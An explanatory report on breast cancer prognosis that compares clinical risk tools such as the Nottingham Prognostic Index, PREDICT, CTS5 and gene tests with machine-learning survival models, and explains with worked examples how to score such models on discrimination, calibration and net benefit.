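# Deep learning versus clinical nomograms for breast cancer prognosis, and how to compare them fairly

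## Prognosis in early breast cancer and how predictions are scored

A breast cancer prognosis is an estimate, usually made soon after surgery, of how likely the cancer is to return or kill the patient. Doctors have long used short formulas based on what a pathologist finds in the removed tumour. Many now also use online calculators such as PREDICT and gene tests such as the 21-gene Recurrence Score. Researchers have trained machine-learning models for the same task, including deep-learning models, which pass a patient's data through many layers of adjustable weights. Many of their papers report that the new model predicts better than the old tool. To judge these claims, a reader needs to know which decision the prediction is meant to inform, how the standard statistical model works, and what the usual scores measure.

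### The decision after surgery

Doctors find most breast cancers before they have spread to distant organs. Surgery then removes all the visible cancer, but cells too few to detect may remain elsewhere in the body. Drug treatment after surgery, called adjuvant treatment, aims to kill these cells or hold them back. The decision to add chemotherapy depends heavily on the estimated risk that the cancer will return. So does the later decision, typically made after five years of hormone therapy, to continue that therapy for some years more. Both treatments can cause significant harm, and they don't benefit a woman whose cancer was never going to return.

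The estimate is based on the pathology report, which gives the tumour's size in millimetres, its grade from 1 (the cells still resemble normal tissue) to 3 (they hardly do), and the number of lymph nodes, mostly from the armpit, that contain cancer. The Nottingham Prognostic Index combines these three items. According to *Improving the Prognostic Ability through Better Use of Standard Clinical Data*, the index is more than thirty years old and still in clinical use. The report also records whether the tumour has receptors for the hormones oestrogen and progesterone, and whether it makes too much of a growth-promoting protein called HER2. Tumours with oestrogen receptors (ER-positive) usually respond to hormone therapy, and drugs such as trastuzumab target HER2.

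Gene tests have mainly been used to decide whether to give chemotherapy for ER-positive, HER2-negative disease. The main trials of these tests differed in how many affected nodes their patients had, as the oncologist Kevin Kalinsky explains in an interview with Clinical Advances in Hematology & Oncology, *The Use of Genomic Assays to Guide Chemotherapy in Breast Cancer* (2026). TAILORx enrolled women with none, RxPONDER enrolled women with one to three, and OPTIMA also included patients with four to nine. OPTIMA tested a 50-gene assay called Prosigna in more than 4,400 patients. Among those aged 40 and over with a low score, outcomes were nearly identical with and without chemotherapy, according to UBC News' *Genomic test co-invented by UBC researchers can help millions of breast cancer* (2026).

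OPTIMA bears on the distinction between prognostic information, which concerns how a patient is likely to fare, and predictive information, which concerns how much a treatment would help her. If chemotherapy cut every woman's risk of recurrence by a quarter, a woman at 8% risk would gain 2 percentage points and a woman at 40% would gain 10, so prognosis alone would show who stood to gain most. But the relative effect need not be the same for everyone. *Transfer Learning and Machine Learning for Training Five-Year Survival Prognostic Models* (Pilgram, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites two relevant trials. In MINDACT, which used a 70-gene test, patients at low genomic risk did well without chemotherapy, but patients at high genomic risk did not necessarily benefit from it. In a trial of women aged 70 and over with high genomic risk, adding chemotherapy to hormone therapy did not improve survival.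 Even an accurate model, if trained only to forecast death or recurrence, does not by itself show how much a treatment would help a patient.

### Censoring and the Cox model

A five-year risk of recurrence is hard to calculate as a simple proportion because follow-up ends at different times for different women. If a woman moves away, or had her operation only three years before the study closed, nobody knows whether she relapsed by year five. Statisticians call such patients censored.

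The way a study handles censored patients, whose follow-up ended early, can greatly change its risk estimate. *Assessing Performance and Clinical Usefulness in Prediction Models With Survival Outcomes* (McLernon, Giardiello and colleagues, 2022) uses data on 686 German women with cancer in their lymph nodes. Within five years, 285 had a recurrence or died, another 280 were censored, and 121 reached year five free of both events. Dividing 285 by 686 gives a five-year risk of 42%, which assumes that every censored woman stayed well. Leaving out the censored women gives 285 out of 406, or 70%, which discards the time during which they did stay well. The standard approach, the Kaplan–Meier method, gives 51%. Each time an event occurs, it calculates the chance of escaping the event among the women still under observation, then multiplies these chances together to get the chance of staying event-free.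 The method assumes that censored women would have fared like those who stayed under observation, which is reasonable when the study simply ended and less so when sick patients drop out.

Death from another cause needs to be handled differently from loss to follow-up, because a woman who dies of a heart attack can no longer have a recurrence of breast cancer. Such a death is called a competing risk. In *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI) for competing risk*, Austin, Putter and colleagues (2022) warn that the ordinary Kaplan–Meier calculation gives a biased estimate when competing risks are present.

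Studies also differ in the event they count, which can be death from any cause, death from breast cancer, any recurrence, or distant recurrence (cancer that reappears in another organ). Readers therefore cannot compare percentages from two studies without knowing which event each one refers to.

To get from an overall figure to a personal one, researchers most often use the Cox proportional hazards model. A hazard is the rate at which an event occurs among people who have not yet had it. The model takes a baseline hazard, shared by all patients, and multiplies it by a factor that depends on the individual. The risk by a given time follows:

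risk by time t = 1 − S₀(t)^exp(Xb)

Here S₀(t) is the baseline survival, the share of reference patients still free of the event at time t. X stands for the patient's characteristics and b for their coefficients, estimated from data. Xb, the prognostic index, is the sum of each characteristic multiplied by its coefficient.

McLernon and colleagues fitted a deliberately simple version to 2,982 women who had surgery in Rotterdam between 1978 and 1993. The event was recurrence or death within five years. Their reference patient has a tumour of 20 mm or less, grade 1 or 2, and no affected nodes. For her Xb is 0 and baseline survival is 0.804, so her risk is 1 − 0.804, or 19.6%. A tumour of 21 to 50 mm adds 0.342 to the index and grade 3 adds 0.362. A woman with both has an index of 0.704, and exp(0.704) is about 2.02, so her hazard is roughly double the baseline. Her risk is 1 − 0.804^2.02, or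 about 36%. Four affected nodes would add another 0.88 and bring her to about 65%. (These women had their operations decades ago, and the percentages do not carry over to patients treated today.)

Strictly, a nomogram is this formula drawn as a chart. Each characteristic has a scale marked in points proportional to its coefficient. Multiplying the Rotterdam coefficients by 100, for instance, gives 34 points for the mid-sized tumour, 36 for grade 3 and 88 for four nodes. The doctor adds these to get 158 and reads the matching risk, 65%, off another scale at the bottom. In oncology, the word now covers nearly any published clinical risk calculator, on paper or online, and this report uses it in that wider sense.

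The model's simplicity depends on several assumptions, and O'Donnell, Cronin and colleagues (2025) list the main ones in *A Systematic Review on Machine Learning Techniques for Survival Analysis in Cancer*. The ratio between two patients' hazards must stay constant over time, and each characteristic must have a linear effect on the logarithm of the hazard unless the analyst specifies a curve. Real data often fit these assumptions imperfectly. A formal test on the Rotterdam data rejected constant ratios (P = 0.001), but McLernon and colleagues inspected the plots, judged the departure weak and kept the model. They did allow the node count to have a nonlinear effect. Analysts can also fit separate models to groups whose baseline hazards differ. *Evaluation and comparison of different breast cancer prognosis scores* does this, with one model for ER-positive patients and another for ER-negative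 patients. Much of the appeal of machine learning in this field is that it might find curves and interactions without an analyst having to specify them.

The usual way of fitting a Cox model estimates the coefficients but not the baseline survival. Royston and Altman (2013), in *External validation of a Cox prognostic model*, complain that medical articles almost never report it. Without the baseline survival, other researchers can work out which of two patients is at higher risk, but not either patient's risk as a percentage.

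### Scoring the ranking

Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher risks to patients who fare worse. The most common measure of it in survival studies is the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model puts in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. Five invented patients are enough to show the calculation.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Outcome |
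|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40% | Recurrence at 1 year |
| Beth | 20% | Recurrence at 2 years |
| Carol | 25% | Well when follow-up ended at 3 years (censored) |
| Dina | 30% | Recurrence at 4 years |
| Eve | 10% | Recurrence at 6 years |

Five patients form ten pairs. A pair is comparable only if it is clear which of the two relapsed first. Carol can be compared with Anna and Beth, who both relapsed while she was still under observation and well, but not with Dina or Eve, because she might have relapsed before or after them. That leaves eight pairs. Anna relapsed first and has the highest predicted risk, so her four pairs are all correct. Beth's 20% is correctly above Eve's 10% but wrongly below the figures for Carol and Dina, who both stayed well longer than she did. Dina is correctly above Eve. Six of the eight pairs are in the right order, so the C-index is 6/8 = 0.75.

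The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is calculated at one fixed time. It is the chance that a patient who had the event by then received a higher predicted risk than a patient who had not. At five years Anna, Beth and Dina have relapsed, Eve has not, and Carol's state is unknown. That gives three pairs, each including Eve, and the predictions rank all three correctly. The AUROC is therefore 1, although the same predictions gave a C-index of 0.75, because the AUROC does not depend on the order in which Anna, Beth and Dina relapsed. In real studies analysts compensate for patients like Carol by giving extra weight to those whose follow-up lasted longer, but the weights would not change the result here.

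AUROC and C-index values for simple breast cancer models are well below 1. When McLernon and colleagues applied the Rotterdam model unchanged to the 686 German women, the five-year AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.72 in the Rotterdam data. Testing a model on patients from a place, period or study that did not supply its training data is called external validation. Royston and Altman built a different Cox model on the Rotterdam women with affected nodes and obtained a C-index of 0.673 there and 0.658 in the German data. They call this modest "but not unusually so" for the setting. The value also depends on how the C-index is calculated. For the model McLernon and colleagues tested, the original C-index was 0.652 in the German data, and a version that reweights for censoring was 0.634. This difference of 0.018, from the same predictions for the same women, is not much smaller than the 0.023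 that the reweighted index gained when they added a new biomarker, the progesterone receptor level, to the model.

### Scoring the percentages

A model can rank patients correctly and still give them inaccurate risks. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, show this by dividing all of a model's predictions by ten. The patients' order and the AUROC stay the same, but a patient whose risk is 40% is now given a prediction of 4%. Researchers check calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates, at several levels of detail.

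The coarsest check, calibration-in-the-large, compares the average predicted risk with the overall event rate, often as a ratio of observed to expected events. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from ovarian cancer. ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, had an AUROC of 0.91 in a validation study of 894 women, but 23% more tumours were malignant than it predicted.

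The calibration slope measures whether a model's predictions are spread too widely or too narrowly. Analysts estimate it by fitting a new regression in the validation data with the model's own prognostic index as the only predictor, and the slope is that predictor's coefficient. The ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low, while a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough.

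Neither figure captures a calibration curve that lies above the ideal line at some risks and below it at others, but the integrated calibration index (ICI) does. Austin, Harrell and van Klaveren (2020) adapted it to survival data in *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI) for survival models*. An individual patient has no observed risk, since she either has the event or does not, so the analyst fits a smooth curve of event rates against predicted risks. The ICI is the average absolute difference between each patient's predicted risk and the event rate on the curve at that prediction. A lower ICI is better, and 0 is perfect.

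A model might assign a risk of 10% to half its patients and 30% to the other half, when the true event rates are 14% and 26%. The average prediction and the overall event rate are both 20%, so calibration-in-the-large is perfect. But each patient's predicted risk is off by 4 percentage points, so the ICI is 0.04. The predictions are also too far apart, which gives a calibration slope of about 0.57.

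By these measures, the Rotterdam model performed well in the German data, with a ratio of observed to expected risk of 1.02, a slope of 1.06 and an ICI of 0.030. Royston and Altman consider poor discrimination arguably more serious than poor calibration, because recalibration, which adjusts a model's outputs to the new population's event rates, can correct inaccurate percentages but not a poor ranking. Their argument is reasonable, but later recalibration does not help a patient who has already been given inaccurate percentages.

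### Scoring the decisions

Neither a good ranking nor accurate percentages guarantee that a model improves anyone's treatment. Net benefit addresses that directly. It starts from a threshold p, the risk at which a patient and her doctor would just choose to treat. The threshold implies a rate of exchange between two kinds of outcome. Someone who would treat at 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each unnecessary treatment counts one ninth as much. With n patients, TP true positives (flagged, and had the event) and FP false positives (flagged, and did not), the formula is:

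net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 women will have the event, and at a 10% threshold a model flags 300 women, of whom 60 will have it. The other 240 are false positives. The model's net benefit is 60/1,000 − (240/1,000) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.033. Treating everyone would reach all 100 women who will have the event but would treat the other 900 unnecessarily, for a net benefit of 0.100 − 0.900 × (0.1/0.9) = 0. Treating no one also has a net benefit of 0. The model is therefore worth using at this threshold, and its advantage is equivalent to finding 33 women per 1,000 who need treatment without treating anyone unnecessarily.

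Where treating everyone is the normal practice, Vickers and colleagues recommend expressing the same result as treatments avoided. Per 1,000 women, the model spares 660 an unnecessary treatment and misses 40 who needed one. If one missed treatment counts as much as nine unnecessary ones, those 40 offset 360 of the 660, leaving a net reduction of 300 unnecessary treatments.

Thresholds vary between patients, so analysts usually plot a decision curve, which shows net benefit over a range of thresholds. For chemotherapy, McLernon and colleagues considered 14% to 23% reasonable, with the lower end for people who fear recurrence more than they fear the treatment. At 23%, the Rotterdam model had a net benefit of 0.267 in the data used to develop it, compared with 0.262 for treating everyone, a difference of half a true positive per 100 women. In the German data, both approaches had a net benefit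 of 0.362.

The model tied with treating everyone because its formula marked every woman in the German study for chemotherapy. All of them had at least one affected node, and even with a small, low-grade tumour, one affected node puts the predicted risk at about 25%, above the highest threshold in the range. Adding the progesterone receptor level raised the five-year AUROC in these women from 0.678 to 0.704, but net benefit at the 23% threshold fell slightly to 0.359.

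## The clinical risk tools in use

The simplest of these tools needs only mental arithmetic, while the most complex combines the pathology report with a laboratory measurement of 21 genes. They also differ in the event they predict and the period they cover. The differences are easier to see with an invented patient, a 60-year-old woman with an ER-positive, HER2-negative, grade 2 tumour of 2.2 cm and one affected lymph node.

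### The Nottingham Prognostic Index

A team in Nottingham published the index in 1982, using records of 387 women treated there. The formula is:

NPI = 0.2 × tumour size in cm + node score + grade

The node score is 1 for no affected nodes, 2 for one to three, and 3 for four or more. The example patient scores 0.44 + 2 + 2 = 4.44. In a commonly quoted table, five-year survival is 93% for scores from 2.0 to 2.4, 85% for scores up to 3.4, 70% up to 5.4, and 50% above that. Her score puts her in the 70% group.

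Size has little weight, since a tumour would have to be 5 cm larger to raise the score as much as one step in grade. The groups also create abrupt jumps. If the pathologist had called her tumour grade 3, she would score 5.44 and fall into the 50% group, but with a grade 3 tumour of 1.9 cm she would score 5.38 and stay in the 70% group. Later work reduced this problem. Wishart, Azzato and colleagues (2010) report in *PREDICT* that the index began with three prognostic groups and grew to six, and that a more recent model gives a survival estimate for each score.

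The index does not include age, receptor status or treatment. Doctors can still use the score to rank patients, but survival has improved greatly since 1982, so the old percentages are far too pessimistic for women diagnosed today.

### Adjuvant! Online

Adjuvant! Online was an American website that estimated a woman's ten-year outlook and how much hormone therapy or chemotherapy would improve it. The user entered the woman's age, general health, tumour size, grade, number of affected nodes and oestrogen receptor status.

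Wishart and colleagues describe how the website's developers estimated mortality. They started with the ten-year survival of American women aged 36 to 69 who were diagnosed with breast cancer between 1988 and 1992, as recorded in the SEER cancer registries. Some of these women had received drug treatment, which improved their survival. The developers therefore estimated how many had been treated, took the size of the benefit from clinical trials, and calculated what survival would have been without treatment. For a new patient, the website used the trial results to estimate how much treatment would improve survival.

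Adjuvant!'s estimates were accurate in a Canadian population but less so in Britain. Among 1,065 women treated in Oxford between 1986 and 1996, it overestimated overall survival by 6%. According to *Internet tools to enhance breast cancer care*, it also could not estimate the benefit of drugs that target HER2. This became a serious gap once trastuzumab was standard treatment. Hsiao, Wishart and colleagues report in *Validation of the PREDICT Breast Version 3.0 Prognostic Tool* that the website is no longer available. Its ageing data and the missing HER2 estimate are plausible but unconfirmed reasons. Adjuvant! still matters to readers of older research because the MINDACT trial used a modified version to decide which women had a high clinical risk.

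### How PREDICT works

Wishart and colleagues built PREDICT as a British alternative, using cancer registry records of 5,694 women in East Anglia who had surgery for breast cancers diagnosed between 1999 and 2003. They fitted separate Cox models for death from breast cancer in ER-positive and ER-negative disease, because the effect of ER status changes over time. A third model used age alone to estimate deaths from other causes.

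The breast cancer models used tumour size, grade, and the number of affected nodes. They also used a new input, whether screening had found the tumour. Among women with otherwise similar ER-positive tumours, those whose cancer was found by screening had a 30% lower hazard of dying from it.

The registry also recorded who had received hormone therapy, so Wishart and colleagues first tried to estimate the effect of treatment from the same data. In ER-positive women, hormone therapy appeared to lower the hazard by only 5%, compared with 32% in the published trials. In ER-negative women, where the trials suggest no effect, it appeared to raise the hazard by 43%. This is probably because doctors chose whom to treat partly by how ill they were, and some women did not take their tablets. PREDICT therefore takes its treatment effects from the Early Breast Cancer Trialists' Collaborative Group, which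 pools the results of randomised trials. The same bias can affect any machine-learning model trained on hospital or registry records. If treatment is an input, switching it from "no" to "yes" does not reliably show what the treatment would do.

Candido dos Reis, Wishart and colleagues (2017), in *An updated PREDICT breast cancer prognostication and treatment benefit prediction model*, give the formula for the risk of dying from breast cancer by time t, leaving other causes of death aside:

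risk = 1 − exp(−exp(PI) × B(t))

PI is the prognostic index, and B(t) is the baseline hazard accumulated up to time t. This is the Cox formula from the previous section in another notation, because the baseline survival S₀(t) equals exp(−B(t)).

*An updated PREDICT breast cancer prognostic model including the benefits and harms* (Grootes, Wishart and Pharoah, 2024) gives the coefficients for version 3.0, which can be used in a worked calculation for the example patient. Suppose she found the lump herself and was diagnosed in 2017.

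| Characteristic | Contribution to PI |
|---|---|
| Age 60 | 0.706 |
| Tumour of 2.2 cm | 1.517 |
| One affected node | 0.466 |
| Grade 2 | 0.705 |
| Diagnosis in 2017 | −0.816 |
| Total | 2.578 |

Her hazard is exp(2.578), or about 13.2, times the baseline. The accumulated baseline hazard at ten years is 0.00263, so hers is 0.0346, which gives a risk of 3.4% without drug treatment. In the trials, hormone therapy multiplied the hazard by 0.68, which lowers her risk to 2.3%. Adding chemotherapy multiplies the hazard by a further 0.78 and lowers her risk to 1.8%, so it would prevent about five more breast cancer deaths per 1,000 women like her over ten years. PREDICT applies the same proportional reduction from chemotherapy to every woman's hazard, although the true reduction may differ between women, as the previous section explained.

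The last step allows for competing risks. Candido dos Reis and colleagues multiply the risk of dying from breast cancer by the chance of not dying from something else, and the risk of dying from something else by the chance of not dying from breast cancer. With a 20% risk from breast cancer and a 10% risk from other causes, the results are 20% × 0.9 = 18% and 10% × 0.8 = 8%. These add up to 26%, but the total risk of death is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%. The approximation leaves out the 2% of women whom each cause alone would have killed within the period. The error is tiny for most younger women and grows when both risks are high, as they often are in old age. Hsiao and colleagues avoid it when calculating overall survival by multiplying the two survival probabilities.

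### PREDICT from version 1 to version 4

The first updates added markers without refitting the model. Version 1.2 added HER2, and version 1.3 added Ki67, a protein found in dividing cells. (*Inclusion of KI67 significantly improves performance of the PREDICT prognostication and prediction*, by Wishart, Rakha and colleagues (2014), calls these versions 2 and 3.) The East Anglian records did not include Ki67, so the developers took its effect from a separate study of 2,436 patients. In ER-positive disease, women with Ki67 in more than 10% of their tumour cells had 1.3 times the hazard of the others. PREDICT multiplies the hazard by 1.16 for a positive result and by 0.89 for a negative one, so that the average multiplier stays at about 1. Adding Ki67 raised the AUROC only slightly, from 0.761 to 0.768, in 1,274 ER-positive women from Nottingham.

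Version 2.0 of PREDICT, published in 2017, corrected two faults in the original. Version 1 sorted tumours into size bands, so its predictions did not change between 18 and 19 mm but jumped between 19 and 20 mm. It also left age out of the breast cancer models and underestimated deaths among women under 40. Candido dos Reis and colleagues reanalysed data from the East Anglian women, now with longer follow-up, and replaced the bands with smooth curves. In ER-positive disease, they found that risk was higher in younger and older women and rose steeply below the age of 35. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 added bisphosphonates (bone-protecting drugs that also lower the risk of recurrence), 15-year predictions and more options for hormone therapy, according to *Comparative validation of PREDICT versions 3.1 and 2.2 for overall survival* (Vreven, Verheul and colleagues, 2025).

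By then, version 2.2 was predicting too many deaths because its data were old and women diagnosed around 2000 had a worse outlook than women diagnosed later. For version 3.0, Grootes and colleagues refitted the model on 35,474 women from the east of England, diagnosed between 2000 and 2017. (Some later papers give 38,909, which matches one sentence in the results but not the abstract, methods or patient table.) The team chose this region partly because its records were more complete. Across England, only 44% of eligible cases had all the necessary data, and 42% were missing oestrogen receptor status.

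The most important addition was the year of diagnosis. In ER-positive disease each later year lowers the hazard by almost 5%, so a woman diagnosed in 2017 has less than half the hazard of an identical woman diagnosed in 2000. If the example patient had been diagnosed in 2000, her untreated risk would have been 7.5% instead of 3.4%, and chemotherapy would have prevented 11 deaths per 1,000 instead of five. Grootes and colleagues don't know exactly why survival improved. The trend remained after they adjusted for the main tumour characteristics and for treatment, and they suggest that better-organised care, newer drugs and better management of relapses may explain it.

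Version 3.0 also includes some of the harms of treatment. Radiotherapy lowers the hazard of dying from breast cancer by about 16%, but at the assumed heart dose it raises the hazard of dying from other causes by about 17%. Chemotherapy raises the hazard of dying from other causes by about 20%. For an older woman with a low-risk tumour, these harms can offset much of the benefit. The new inputs include smoking and progesterone receptor status. *Incorporating progesterone receptor expression into the PREDICT breast prognostic model* estimated the effect of progesterone receptor status from 45,088 patients in 49 studies.

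Refitting even a conventional model takes judgement. The curve that best fitted the ER-positive data had the hazard rising with tumour size up to 7.4 cm and then falling. Grootes and colleagues thought a fall unlikely and chose a curve that levels off instead. Only 414 women had ER-positive tumours above 7.5 cm, and 80 of them died of breast cancer, so the evidence for a fall was limited. The fall might still be real, since very large tumours have grown for a long time without killing the patient and may be less aggressive. Grootes and colleagues could see the fall and correct for it because a Cox model has a visible curve for each characteristic, whereas a similar dip in a machine-learning model may go unnoticed.

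The public website now runs version 3.1, according to *External validation of PREDICT Breast v3.1 for overall survival in international cohorts* (Verheul, Doornkamp and colleagues, 2026). This version has a revised baseline hazard, so its figures differ from those in the worked example. According to *PREDICT version 3.1 overestimates survival in older women with breast cancer*, the earlier baseline reflected average outcomes among treated patients. A tool that adds the benefit of treatment afterwards should start from outcomes in untreated patients.

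A preprint, *PREDICT breast v4.0*, describes a further refit on 172,208 cases from across the UK. The developers randomly assigned half the cases to building the model and half to testing it, and found slightly better calibration and discrimination than with version 3.1. Both halves came from the same hospitals and years, so this was not an external validation. The website still used version 3.1 when Verheul and colleagues published their paper in April 2026.

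PREDICT's website had more than 20,000 visits in October 2016, and Dutch and international guidelines recommend the tool. Doctors at the Cambridge Breast Unit usually advise against chemotherapy if it would lower the ten-year risk of breast cancer death by less than 3 percentage points, and recommend it if the reduction would be more than 5 points. Between those figures, the decision depends more on the patient's preferences. However, PREDICT omits newer drugs such as CDK4/6 inhibitors, which stop cancer cells from dividing, and it does not predict recurrence, because the English registry data did not include it.

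Not everyone uses the same version of Predict. Vreven and colleagues reported in December 2025 that Dutch guidelines still recommended version 2.2, and the older Predict website has a banner directing visitors to the newer one. The choice of version can change a woman's treatment. Grootes and colleagues applied both versions to 32,408 women from the West Midlands and grouped them by ten-year risk of breast cancer death. Version 2.2 put 10,053 at medium or high risk, which would make them candidates for chemotherapy, and version 3.0 moved 38% of these to low risk. A new machine-learning model might therefore be better calibrated than version 2.2 merely because its training data are more recent.

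### CTS5 and late recurrence

The Clinical Treatment Score post-5 years (CTS5) estimates the risk of distant recurrence between years five and ten, to help decide whether to continue hormone therapy after five years. A risk calculated at diagnosis is a poor guide to that decision because it includes the years the woman has already survived.

The developers built it on 4,735 postmenopausal women from ATAC, a trial of hormone therapies, and tested it on 6,711 from another trial, BIG 1-98. All had ER-positive disease and had reached year five without a distant recurrence. The formula is:

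CTS5 = 0.438 × node score + 0.988 × (0.093 × size − 0.001 × size² + 0.375 × grade + 0.017 × age)

Size is in millimetres, and any tumour above 30 mm counts as 30. The node score runs from 0 for no affected nodes to 4 for more than nine. Because of the negative term, each extra millimetre adds less to the score as tumours get larger. A score below 3.13 means the risk of a late distant recurrence is under 5%, and a score above 3.86 means it is over 10%. The example patient scores 0.438 + 0.988 × 3.332 = 3.73, so her risk is between 5% and 10%.

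Doctors can use the free online calculator to identify women whose risk of late recurrence is so low that more years of hormone therapy would help them little. The score is purely prognostic, so estimates of the benefit of continuing have to come from trials that compared longer with shorter treatment.

### The 21-gene and 70-gene tests

Gene tests measure how active particular genes are in the tumour by the amount of RNA each one produces. The Recurrence Score covers 16 cancer-related genes and five reference genes used to correct for differences in sample quality. High activity in genes linked to cell division raises the score, and high activity in genes linked to the oestrogen receptor lowers it. The 16 include the genes for the oestrogen receptor, the progesterone receptor, HER2 and Ki67, so the test overlaps considerably with a full pathology report, though it measures these features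 on a finer scale.

Researchers chose the genes using 447 patients from three studies. They then tested how well the score predicted distant recurrence within ten years in 668 women with ER-positive, node-negative cancer who had taken tamoxifen, a hormone therapy, in the NSABP B-14 trial. The laboratory now reports the score on a scale from 0 to 100, along with the risk of distant recurrence at nine years, assuming hormone therapy alone, and an estimate of the benefit of chemotherapy. For women over 50 without affected nodes, doctors generally recommend chemotherapy at scores of 26 or higher, a threshold based on the TAILORx trial.

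The 70-gene test, sold as MammaPrint, came from a comparison of 78 tumours at the Netherlands Cancer Institute. The patients were under 55 and had no affected nodes. The researchers looked for genes whose activity differed between patients who developed distant metastases within five years and those who did not. The laboratory compares a new tumour with the resulting pattern, calculates a continuous index from −1 to 1, and reports a low or high risk. Treatment decisions mostly depend on whether the index is above or below zero. Because a low or high result doesn't give a patient's risk as a percentage, an ICI is not a suitable measure for comparing the test with PREDICT.

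Neither test uses tumour size or the number of affected nodes. Vreven and colleagues note that both began as prognostic tests for distant recurrence, and that researchers still debate how much independent information they give about the benefit of chemotherapy. In 2014 Wishart and colleagues complained that nobody had published the calibration and discrimination of the Recurrence Score's risk predictions, or shown how much the score added to PREDICT. They had an interest as PREDICT's developers, but their complaint was fair, because a test that costs far more than a free calculator should add information the calculator lacks.

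### RSClin

RSClin combines the Recurrence Score with the patient's age and the tumour's size and grade. Exact Sciences, which sells the 21-gene test, provides RSClin to doctors. RSClin can estimate quite different risks for two women with the same Recurrence Score, for example when one has a small grade 1 tumour and the other a large grade 3 tumour.

RSClin is based on data from 10,004 women with hormone receptor-positive, HER2-negative, node-negative cancer in the NSABP B-14 and TAILORx trials. Its developers fitted Cox models for distant recurrence in each trial and combined the results into one estimate for each patient. The tool reports her ten-year risk of distant recurrence with hormone therapy alone and how many percentage points chemotherapy would lower it by. In RSClin, the proportional reduction from chemotherapy is larger at higher Recurrence Scores, whereas PREDICT applies the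 same proportional reduction to everyone. The two tools can therefore give a woman a similar prognosis but differ enough in their estimates of chemotherapy's benefit to change whether it seems worthwhile.

The original RSClin does not apply to the example patient because she has an affected node. A later version covers women with one to three affected nodes.

### What each tool predicts

The three tools give the example patient different risks, partly because they predict different outcomes over different periods. The Nottingham table implies a 30% chance of death within five years. PREDICT 3.0 gives an untreated risk of 3.4% over ten years, and CTS5 gives 5% to 10% for a period that starts only in year five. Much of the gap between the Nottingham and PREDICT figures comes from the decades separating their patient groups, and PREDICT's figure covers only deaths from breast cancer. CTS5 counts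 distant recurrences, which women can live with for years, and assumes that the patient has already taken hormone therapy. A new model trained to predict any recurrence within five years would be predicting a different outcome from all three.

| Tool | Inputs | Outcome | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nottingham Prognostic Index | Size, nodes, grade | Survival, by group | Often quoted at 5 years |
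| Adjuvant! Online (no longer available) | Age, general health, size, nodes, grade, ER | Death and relapse, with and without treatment | 10 years from diagnosis |
| PREDICT 3.1 | Age, size, nodes, grade, ER, smoking, treatment; if known, HER2, progesterone receptor, Ki67 and detection by screening | Death from breast cancer and from other causes, with and without treatment | 5, 10 and 15 years from surgery |
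| CTS5 | Age, size, nodes, grade | Distant recurrence after 5 years of hormone therapy | Years 5 to 10 |
| Recurrence Score | Activity of 21 genes | Distant recurrence with hormone therapy | 9 years on current node-negative reports; originally 10 |
| 70-gene test | Activity of 70 genes | Low or high risk of distant recurrence | Developed on metastases within 5 years |
| RSClin (node-negative version) | Recurrence Score, age, size, grade | Distant recurrence, with and without chemotherapy | 10 years |

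## How machine-learning models turn patient data into a risk

The developers of PREDICT had to decide which curves to allow for age and tumour size. Machine-learning methods find such curves automatically, by adjusting a flexible formula until its predictions fit the outcomes of past patients. In their standard form, most need a known outcome for every patient, which censored patients don't have. Ordinary yes-or-no classifiers typically ignore these patients, as Kvamme, Borgan and Scheel (2019) point out in *Time-to-Event Prediction with Neural Networks and Cox Regression*. Survival versions use the fact that a censored woman was still well when her follow-up ended.

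### Random survival forests

A survival tree sorts patients into groups through a series of yes-or-no splits, such as whether a woman has more than three affected nodes. A random survival forest averages the results of many trees, often 1,000. Ishwaran, Kogalur and colleagues (2008), in *Random survival forests*, grow each tree in three steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the patients, with some appearing more than once and about 37% left out.
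2. Pick a few characteristics at random, try their possible cut-offs, and keep the split that produces the largest difference in survival between the two resulting groups. The usual yardstick is the log-rank test, which takes censoring into account.
3. Split each new group in the same way, and stop when a further split would leave too few deaths in a group.

Each final group, or leaf, then gets its own risk estimate. Suppose a leaf contains ten women. One dies after a year, one leaves the study (is censored) after two years, and one dies after three. At each death, the method divides the number of deaths by the number of women still under observation. It then adds the results, which gives 1/10 + 1/8 = 0.225. The censored woman counts in the first denominator but not in the second. The sum is the accumulated hazard, and it corresponds to a three-year risk of 1 − exp(−0.225), or about 20%.

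A new patient falls into one leaf of every tree, and the forest averages the cumulative hazards of those leaves. Because the trees are built from different samples of patients and different characteristics, their errors partly cancel out. Several splits on tumour size can approximate a curve, and a split on age that appears only among ER-negative women represents an interaction between age and ER status. The patients left out of each tree provide a built-in test of accuracy.

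Forests can handle missing values as they grow. Before splitting a group, the method of Ishwaran and colleagues fills each gap with a value drawn at random from the other patients in that group. After the split, it erases those values and draws again within the smaller groups, whose members are more alike. Ishwaran and colleagues tested this by deleting values from the records of 312 people with liver disease. They call the replacements accurate when 5% to 10% of values were missing, but for bilirubin, the most important blood test, the typical error was 3.2 to 3.5 units, compared with about 4.4 from filling every gap with the average. The forest's predictions barely worsened, probably because other characteristics carried some of the same information.

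### Gradient boosting

Boosting also combines many small models, usually trees, but builds them one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The first model might give every patient the same hazard. The program then calculates a residual for each patient. In a version based on the Cox model, this is the number of events she had (0 or 1) minus the number the current model predicted during her follow-up. If the model predicted 0.3 events, a woman who relapsed has a residual of 0.7 and a woman who was censored has one of −0.3. The longer a censored woman stayed well, the more her record lowers the estimated hazard.

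Next, the program fits a small tree to the residuals and adds a fraction of its output, perhaps a tenth, to the model. It repeats this many times. After too many rounds, the model starts to fit chance patterns in the training data. O'Donnell and colleagues describe the usual safeguard, which is to stop when predictions for a separate set of patients no longer improve.

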